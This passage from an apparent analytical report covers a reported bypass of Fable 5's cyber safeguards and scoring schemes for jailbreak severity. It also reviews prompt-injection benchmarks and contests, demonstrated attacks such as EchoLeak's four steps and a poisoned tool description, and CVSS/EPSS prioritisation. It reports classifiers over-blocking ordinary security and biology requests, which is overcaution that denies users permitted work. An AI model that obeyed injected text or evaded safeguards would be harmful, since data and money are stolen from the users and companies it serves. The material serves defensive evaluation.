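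The government's technical judgement is also reported second-hand. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Four days before the controls ended, CNAS still considered the severity of the bypass contested.

Anthropic's description of the bypass also changed. On 12 June the company said it had seen a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It mentioned the exploit code on 30 June, after reviewing the report with the government and Amazon for two weeks.

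### The safety margin

A classifier that has to separate attackers from defenders will make mistakes, because both groups look for flaws in software. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Soon after the model's return, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

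| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malicious software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
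| Benign use | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, although the margin catches some |

The Amazon researchers made a request that looked benign and got mostly low-risk dual-use results. Anthropic describes the bypass as minor, saying it entered the safety margin without reaching the behaviour the margin guards against. That description fits the vulnerabilities the model found, but it fits the exploit less well, because Anthropic's own list classes writing exploits as high-risk, whether or not a weaker model could have written the same one.

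An invented example shows what a wider margin costs. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with an average of 0, scores for harmful ones follow a normal distribution with an average of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The company can choose the score at which blocking begins:

| Blocking begins at | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
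|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

If users send a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 blocks about 14 more harmful requests and about 136,000 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful answer could do, which is why Anthropic accepted a wide margin for a model with unusual hacking ability.

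Users immediately noticed that Fable 5's security filters blocked ordinary requests. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post if it had some connection to security. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a block. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports both complaints. The biology filters were also strict, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes testing them with the question "What is protein?" Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which could be a problem for companies with strict privacy obligations.

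The classifier that Anthropic trained after the suspension blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is for a static attack, and an attacker who adapted the wording might do better. Even with the wording fixed, a 1% chance per attempt would give an attacker a 50% chance of success after about 69 independent tries. Anthropic adds that when the model responds, the information may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

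Moussouris had written that the vulnerability "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier interrupts more harmless coding and debugging than the old one did.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, is still an early draft. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

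- Capability gain (g) is measured against existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth (b) is how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization (w) is how little work and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability (d) is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, from 0 (informational) through 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high) to 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If L is the conversion from total to level, the rules are

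$$\mathrm{CJS}_{\text{initial}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g=0\\ L(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g>0\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{CJS}_{\text{final}}\ge\mathrm{CJS}_{\text{initial}}$$

Under the second rule, an assessor may use judgement to raise the level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, such as that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or that it becomes much more dangerous when combined with another.

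One of the published examples concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell. The flaw is public and every security scanner detects it, so g is 0. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the same jailbreak would have received a higher level then.

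By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. If an assessor gave it even one point for capability gain, the other axes would count too. It would score high on discoverability because the wording was soon in the headlines, but the manual steps would reduce its score for ease of weaponization.

The result therefore depends heavily on the first axis and on who scores it. Forbidding assessors to lower a level does little to stop a company from grading itself too generously, because it can still do so by setting g to zero. AI Frontiers supports the scale but objects that AI companies have a reason to be lenient when they grade jailbreaks in their own products. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recommends moving this work to an independent standards group, such as the security organisation OWASP.

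CNAS proposed a different set of four axes for the US government to use, a few days before Anthropic published its own. The two sets mostly overlap:

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are the abilities it unlocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much work does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | no separate axis |
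| Does it work in long agent tasks or only for single answers? | no separate axis | Depth |
| How many people could get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

A measure of depth would have helped describe UK AISI's results on Fable 5, because the Institute got single answers within hours but couldn't reliably complete long tasks even after days. Anthropic's draft doesn't directly record that difference, although the difference partly affects the scores for capability gain and ease of weaponization.

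### What a score would have predicted

A score of CJS-0 on 12 June would have implied that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, and no public evidence of harm contradicts this. The score would not have predicted the suspension, because officials were reacting to two things the scale does not measure, the abilities of the model behind the safeguards and, by Sacks's account, Amodei's refusal to act. An agreed score might have changed the decision, but only if the government had trusted the company's comparison with weaker models or had time to repeat it.

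A jailbreak's severity also differs from the chance that someone will use it, a problem security teams have had with severity scores for ordinary software flaws. Resilient Cyber adds that the damage depends on where a company has installed the model. A jailbreak that does little harm in a customer service chatbot could be disastrous in an agent that can change the company's live systems, but the four axes don't account for this.

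A score also describes only one jailbreak at one moment. A low score for the Amazon bypass would not have helped predict whether UK AISI, or a malicious attacker, was about to extend a different attack to long tasks.

### Later tests and looser filters

As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI searched for one in July without finding any. When the model returned, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a website where researchers submit security flaws. AI Frontiers considers its terms unusually open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay, so researchers may put less effort into it than into the earlier bounties, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published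 what they have found through it.

The main revisions since then have narrowed the safety margin. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. With a better classifier, Anthropic was therefore willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the biology requests that the old one had diverted. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

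Anthropic later changed its cyber rules as well. The next version, Fable 5.1, has safeguards against the same risky exchanges, but Anthropic lets it look for vulnerabilities in source code. Users can now get much of what the Amazon researchers got through a bypass simply by asking for it.

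## Prompt injection against AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. The model repeatedly picks a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. In prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, the user is usually innocent, and the attacker is whoever wrote the email, shared file or hotel review that the agent reads.

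The attack is possible because most agents feed the developer's rules, the user's request and any outside material to the model as one body of text, so the model has to infer which sentences are instructions from its user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US testing body CAISI published in January 2025, calls the attack the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

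### Why permissions matter

An agent that can only summarise email might give its owner a false summary. If it can also send messages, it could forward the whole inbox to a stranger. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in a Microsoft service for software projects could make a coding agent fetch sensitive data using the developer's permissions.

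A rough formula separates the model's part in the harm from the product's:

$$H=N\,r\,q\,s\,v$$

H is the expected loss and N is the number of injected texts the attacker plants. An agent reads each text with probability r, and the model then follows it with probability q. The rest of the system lets the resulting action go through with probability s, and each successful attack causes the victim a loss of v.

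Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 emails containing malicious instructions, agents read half of them, and the model obeys 1% of those. If nothing else stops the action, the criminal hijacks 50 agents. If the product asks users to approve every message to a new recipient, and they refuse nine times in ten, the number falls to five. A model that obeyed only 0.1% of the emails it read would achieve the same reduction. Most tests measure only how often the model obeys, and they assume attackers of very different skill.

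### AgentDojo's fixed attacks

Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024, and it became the standard benchmark. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has an ordinary task from its user and encounters injected text with instructions to do something else, such as pay the attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions.

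Older models did badly. *Kairos* (2026) gives results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with no added defence. *GRAD* (2026) gives them for the newer DeepSeek Flash:

| Setting | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 43.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Slack | 88.6% | 1 of 20 |
| Travel | 21.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Workspace | 35.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Overall | 47.0% | 1.4% |

The two teams used different sets of scenarios, so the exact gap means little. But *GRAD* confirmed that the injected text reached DeepSeek Flash in every run, so the low score isn't due to the agent never seeing the attack.

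*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports no successful attacks against two current models in 20 banking scenarios each. This sample is small enough that an attack with a 14% success rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing all 20 times. In further runs with a separate gateway checking the agents' actions, the same two models attempted seven actions for the attacker, including payments and two password changes, and the gateway blocked them all.

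AgentDojo's attacks have been public for two years, so a defence can score well by recognising their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with attacks that adapt. Over a small number of rounds, a language model is shown which injected texts have worked so far, generates a possible explanation, and writes a new text. Its only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded. The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask for, so each text has to work across several different requests.

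Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. Only Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, did the same against the adapted attacks. A filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern across published defences.

Ma, Li and colleagues also found that attacks work much more often when the user's request is vague. An agent told to pay a stated sum to a named person has little reason to do anything else, but an agent told to deal with whatever an email asks for has to take its instructions from the email. People often make vague requests like this, so a benchmark full of precise ones will make agents look safer than they are.

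### CAISI's hijacking experiment

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had already shown how much the choice of attack matters. Its staff tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. With red-teamers from UK AISI, the staff then developed new attacks using some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

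The new attacks also worked in the other three settings without redesign. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the particular agent, though the testers had practised on the same model.

CAISI then tested five attacker tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57%, but that figure doesn't show the most important differences between the tasks. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program worked often and would let the attacker do almost anything on the user's computer. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often, but a single success would do serious damage.

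Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%, but some cases were much harder than others, as with jailbreak requests.

### Two open competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a month-long public contest with $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 simulated jobs such as medical clerk and shopping assistant. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed on every type of harmful behaviour, so evaluators could not distinguish the models by whether an attack existed.

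Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. For forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 36.8% for hidden attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. These rates are per session, and a session could include several attempts. The 62,000 successes were about 3.4% of all attempts.

The organisers collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attempt was enough to break the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attempts were enough for nearly all behaviours on most models.

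*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest with 464 participants, 13 newer models and about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing what the agent had done. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

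The researchers argue that the rates are an upper bound on real vulnerability to a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. That information did give participants an advantage, but the rates are averages that include every beginner's failed attempts, whereas a criminal who has found a working attack will reuse it. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% rate therefore reflects how long it takes to find an attack more than how well a finished attack works.

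Attacks transferred easily from strong models to weak ones but not the other way. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant one. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

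### Ability and resistance

More capable models might be expected to see through more attacks. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how often the first contest's attacks worked on them. It summarised the relationship with R squared:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here yᵢ is the attack success rate on model i, ŷᵢ is the rate that the best-fitting straight line predicts from that model's GPQA score, and ȳ is the average rate across models. The result was 0.097, so differences in GPQA score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success rate.

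The follow-up contest produced almost the same result. More capable models were slightly harder to attack (r = −0.31, r² = 0.096). But with 13 models, the 95% range for the true correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so a fairly strong link is still possible. Within the Claude family, resistance rose with capability. Across companies, Dziemian and colleagues think the way each developer trains its models matters more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

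### Newer models and persistent attackers

Developers have since made their models harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol of 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for attacks in outside material. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, as significantly more robust.

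The companies are hard to rank on such figures because they publish different ones. VentureBeat noted that Google's Gemini 3 report gave only the improvement over earlier models, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 report didn't show how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts.

That growth can be large. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, in which a strong attack's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred, so here too some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

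The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running Opus 4.6, in which about 6,000 attempts failed. He accepts that the developers' training is working but still advises against using such a model where one injection could cause irreversible damage. His caution is reasonable because, after 6,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than one similar attempt in 2,000 would succeed. At that rate, 50 of 100,000 hostile emails could still succeed.

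### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

The best-documented flaw in a deployed agent is EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) sets out the attack, which needed no account at the victim's company and no click from the victim:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions.
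2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential data into its answer, as part of the address of an image.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image and so sends the data outside the company.

The attack got past Copilot's classifier for detecting injections, a filter that removed external links, and browser rules on which sites could load content. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no customers attacked this way.

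The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers stole data in all of their repeated tests. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer and network might have held no trace of the theft. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

In a third demonstration, in April 2025, Invariant Labs built a fake tool that offered a random daily fact and could be installed alongside a genuine WhatsApp tool. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) explains that text in the fake tool's description made the agent send the user's message history to a stranger through the WhatsApp tool. Asking the user for permission did not prevent this, because the user had already approved WhatsApp.

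Researchers have kept finding such flaws despite the better scores. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

### What criminals have tried

There is less evidence about criminals, and it mostly concerns attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These pages show that someone attempted the attack, but only payment records could confirm that an agent sent money. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

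SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point detected about five times as many prompt injections in May 2026 as in March, and that they approached 1% of all the prompts it observed. The detected injections did not necessarily succeed. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, about half of the detections would be false alarms.

Two scans of the public web give a better idea of what people plant there. Google searched a large archive of web pages for typical injection phrases and had people check the results. It found mostly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. A few injections were crude attempts to steal data or delete files, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025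 and February 2026.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 sites, or about one site in 87,000. Site operators had written 80.6% of the injections. Only 1.8% were in comments or other user contributions, although most benchmarks model an attacker who writes on someone else's page. In trials on 13 models, the injections worked at most 8% of the time.

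Both scans looked for known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. A careful attacker would avoid those phrases, and many of the contest winners' attacks would have to avoid them to pass a filter. These collections overrepresent clumsy attacks, as did the sample of phishing pages that confused a commercial detector. They also leave out private email, through which EchoLeak would have arrived.

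The security company Zenity put decoy AI services on the internet, including agents and model servers, and recorded who attacked them. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reports that attacks began almost immediately. Intruders tried to run their own work on exposed models at the owner's expense, and exploited known flaws in the surrounding software, sometimes within a day of the flaws being published. Zenity gives no count of prompt injections. The result fits criminals' preference for simple methods, but a decoy without a real user's inbox is unlikely to receive an attack like EchoLeak.

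### How the tests compare with the incidents

| Setting | Attacker's position | Goal | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text in a simulated email, file or page | A set task, such as a payment | Copying a public attack |
| Follow-up contest | Text in one source, with the conversation visible | A harmful action, usually concealed | About 12 to 200 attempts per success |
| EchoLeak | One email, with no view of the conversation | Confidential company data | Specialist research |
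| Live websites | Usually the operator's own page | Promotion, pranks, blocking AI systems, some theft | Writing a few lines |
| Decoys | Direct connection to an exposed server | Free computing, control of software | Often automated tools |

The contests are a poor guide to how often agents currently meet a serious attack, because they gave attackers more information than anyone planting text on a website has and attracted people far more skilled than most who write for the web. They were better at predicting how agents fail. In the 2025 contest, agents were especially prone to leaking data and taking forbidden actions because of text in outside material, and EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both combined these two failures.

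But testing the simulated agents could not show how data got out in EchoLeak, because that depended on how Microsoft's product displayed an answer. A different product running the same model might not have had the flaw.

### Failures of the model and of the product

EchoLeak depended on failures in both the model and the product. The model followed instructions from a stranger's email, and the product let the model's answer both draw on confidential files and trigger a request to an outside server. Preventing either failure would have stopped the theft.

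In other cases, a better model might not have helped much. Coding agents routinely load a file called AGENTS.md, in which a project's owners tell them how to work. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that agents will read anything in it. An agent that trusts this file is doing what its designers intended, so the weakness lies in who can write the file and what the agent may run. The break-ins on Zenity's decoys often involved only exposed servers and unpatched software, with no failure of the model.

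The format in which a product gives a web page to a model also affects how often injections succeed. Khodayari and colleagues measured an 8% success rate against small models reading plain text. When the product kept the page's structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main article, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

NIST's request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions one established remedy, which is to give each agent only the permissions it needs. Such controls can work well without making the agent useless. On AgentDojo, *Kairos* cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 2.7% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 59.8% to 69.5%. A detector that tried to recognise injections let 9.5% of attacks succeed and reduced task completion to 24.0%. The attacks were fixed, so an adaptive attacker might do better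 against both defences.

Strict limits can also block useful work. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* reduced the share of ordinary banking tasks that agents completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. Still, a rule against paying unknown accounts holds however persuasive the injected text is, much as a certificate for an image classifier holds against attacks nobody has invented yet. But like the certificate, the rule covers only the routes its designer thought of. A rule about whom Copilot could email would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left through an image.

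## Software vulnerabilities and cyber red-teaming

There are too few recorded attacks on AI agents to check a robustness test against them statistically. Attacks on ordinary software are much better documented. Each publicly known flaw gets a number, called a CVE identifier, and several organisations track which of these flaws attackers later exploit.

Security teams have to choose which flaws to repair first. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of hundreds of companies that typically fixed only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. Two widely used scores help teams choose. CVSS rates how severe a flaw could be, and EPSS forecasts whether anyone will exploit it.

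### Severity and likelihood

FIRST, an international association of security teams, owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A CVSS base score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on fixed properties of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much damage a successful attack could do. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, base scores describe "system-agnostic, worst-case severity". They therefore closely resemble general worst-case evaluations, although experts assign them by judgement instead of searching for the most damaging attack.

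EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers train a machine learning model on attacks detected by sensors around the world and publish new scores every day. The third version used 1,477 facts about each flaw, including its age, its vendor and its CVSS ratings. Published exploit code contributed most to the scores.

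EPSS is only partly analogous to a threat-model-specific evaluation, because it forecasts what attackers as a whole will do rather than what a specific attacker could do to a specific system. But both depend on attackers' goals and abilities, which the CVSS base score mostly leaves out.

### Coverage and efficiency

Let E be the set of flaws that attackers exploit during some period, R the set that a company chose to repair, and N the number of flaws it chose from. The usual measures are

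$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|R\cap E|}{|E|}\qquad \text{efficiency}=\frac{|R\cap E|}{|R|}\qquad \text{effort}=\frac{|R|}{N}$$

Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the company repaired, and efficiency is the share of repaired flaws that were exploited.

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 50 of them. A company that repairs the 500 most severe flaws fixes 40 of those 50, so its coverage is 80% and its efficiency is 8%. A second company repairs the 100 flaws forecast as most likely to be exploited and also fixes 40 of the 50. It has the same coverage with a fifth as many repairs, so its efficiency is 40%.

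High coverage alone proves little, because a company that picked 500 flaws at random would still catch about 25 of the 50. Dividing coverage by effort corrects for this and gives 1 for a random choice, 1.6 for the first company and 8 for the second.

Jacobs and colleagues compared EPSS and CVSS scores from 1 December 2022 with the attacks detected over the next 30 days. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* repeated the comparison for the version released in March 2025.

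| Comparison | Rule for repairs | Effort | Coverage | Coverage ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022, equal coverage | CVSS 7 or above | 58.1% | 82.1% | 1.4 |
| | EPSS v3 0.088 or above | 7.3% | 82% | 11.2 |
| December 2022, equal effort | CVSS 9.1 or above | about 15% | 33.5% | 2.2 |
| | EPSS v3, highest scores | about 15% | 90.4% | 6.0 |
| EPSS v4 release, equal coverage | CVSS 7 or above | 50.7% | 74.6% | 1.5 |
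| | EPSS v4, highest scores | 6% | about 75% | about 12 |

By this measure, the popular rule of fixing every vulnerability rated 7 or above is only moderately better than choosing at random. EPSS achieves the same coverage with about an eighth of the work.

The December 2022 forecasts were also accurate as probabilities. Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for exploited, 0 for not), so lower is better. About 4% of flaws had detected attacks that month, and a forecast of 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04.

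### An outside test with a fixed budget

EPSS's developers ran both of those comparisons and counted any detected attempt as exploitation, even if it failed. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) used a stricter outcome, counting a flaw only if the US cyber security agency CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The study took each flaw's scores 30 days after publication, used each system to select 5% of the flaws, and checked which ones entered the catalogue in the following 180 days.

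| Flaws published | Number picked | Later listed by CISA | In the EPSS picks | In the CVSS picks | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

EPSS clearly did better on the 2025 flaws. The 2026 result is too close, and based on too few flaws, to show which system is better. In each period, the two lists combined missed more than half of the flaws that CISA later added.

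CVSS scores are also too coarse to determine the whole list in a test like this. They have one decimal place, so only 101 values are possible, and 3,743 of the 2025 flaws were tied at 9.8 for the last 1,678 places. Of the flaws later exploited, three scored above 9.8 and six scored exactly 9.8. If the last places were filled at random from the tied flaws, the list would catch about 5.7 exploited flaws on average (3 + 6 × 1,678/3,743). The best possible choice would catch nine, well short of EPSS's 16.

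Different organisations can also give the same flaw different CVSS scores. One flaw published in December 2025 was rated 9.9 after a week. After a month, Martinuz and Ceravolo's rules used the US government's vulnerability database rating of 8.8 instead, which moved the flaw off the CVSS list. Over the same three weeks, its EPSS score rose from 3.5% to 63.8%, and CISA listed it in March 2026.

EPSS's coverage was lower here than in its developers' tests, at 40% compared with 75% or more, partly because of the test's design. By the 30-day point, CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 flaws, and Martinuz and Ceravolo left these out because nobody needs a forecast for them. About 70% of the listings in the whole period therefore came before the test began. A company that waits a month for better information will be too late for most of the flaws that matter. EPSS has also improved since then.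 Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the version released in June 2026 scored 0.633 on a ranking measure, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and 1 for a perfect model.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

The security company VulnCheck found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in those six months (Garrity, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). The ratio was 1.9% a year earlier, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 (VulnCheck, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). In November 2026 it was still about 1.4%, although more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026).

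The share of published flaws that attackers exploit has fallen because AI tools find flaws faster than attackers use them. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites Cisco's security researchers, who found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37%. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had already exploited one of them. The flaws that AI finds don't seem to be unusually attractive to attackers, since VulnCheck had evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

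The 1.4% is not the chance that a new flaw will ever be exploited. Some of the 495 flaws were published years earlier, and attackers may still turn to those published in 2026. The count also depends on what the counter accepts as exploitation:

| Source | What it counts | Number of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| EPSS v4 | Any attempt that its sensors detect, per month | about 12,000 |
| VulnCheck | First evidence of exploitation, January to June 2026 | 495 |
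| Google | Exploited flaws, January to August 2026 | 141 |

The Google figure, from Greig (2026) in *Google*, already exceeds the 127 for all of 2025. A forecast may look excellent under the first definition and mediocre under the third. Likewise, the choice of judge in a jailbreak test can change the result more than the choice of attack does.

### What the two scores leave out

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures "Severity, not Risk", and FIRST recommends adjusting it for current threats and for the user's own systems. The poor results apply to the common practice of using the base score alone to decide what to repair, not to CVSS used as FIRST recommends. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale could be misused in the same way.

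EPSS has different gaps. Most of its training data comes from sensors that recognise known attack patterns, so they don't record attacks that match none of those patterns. The sensors also mostly monitor internet-facing computers, and Jacobs and colleagues warn that they are less suited to detecting attacks on cars, medical devices and industrial equipment. A low score for a vulnerability in such equipment may only reflect a lack of monitoring.

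EPSS also cannot score a flaw that nobody has published. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 23.43% of VulnCheck's 495 flaws on or before the day they were published, so no ranking of published flaws could have protected anyone from the first attacks on them.

Small monthly probabilities also add up. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) found very low EPSS scores for some assets and converted them to yearly figures by assuming that the score stays the same. If p is the 30-day probability, the chance over a year is

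$$1-(1-p)^{365/30}$$

so a flaw with a 1% score has about an 11.5% chance of being exploited within the year.

If every company fixed only the flaws with high EPSS scores, attackers would have a reason to exploit the others, though Jacobs and colleagues knew of no sign of this in 2023. EPSS's developers can respond by retraining the model, but new training data also changes what a given score means. Empirical Security's *EPSS* shows that the effort required at a given threshold shifted between versions 3 and 4, so a company can't keep using 0.088 as its cut-off indefinitely.

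Despite these gaps, forecasts based on attackers' behaviour have a better record than ratings of worst-case severity. This success would be hard to repeat for AI safeguards. EPSS's developers can learn from thousands of exploited flaws every month, but no comparable public record exists for jailbreaks or prompt injections.

### Rehearsing attacks on banks

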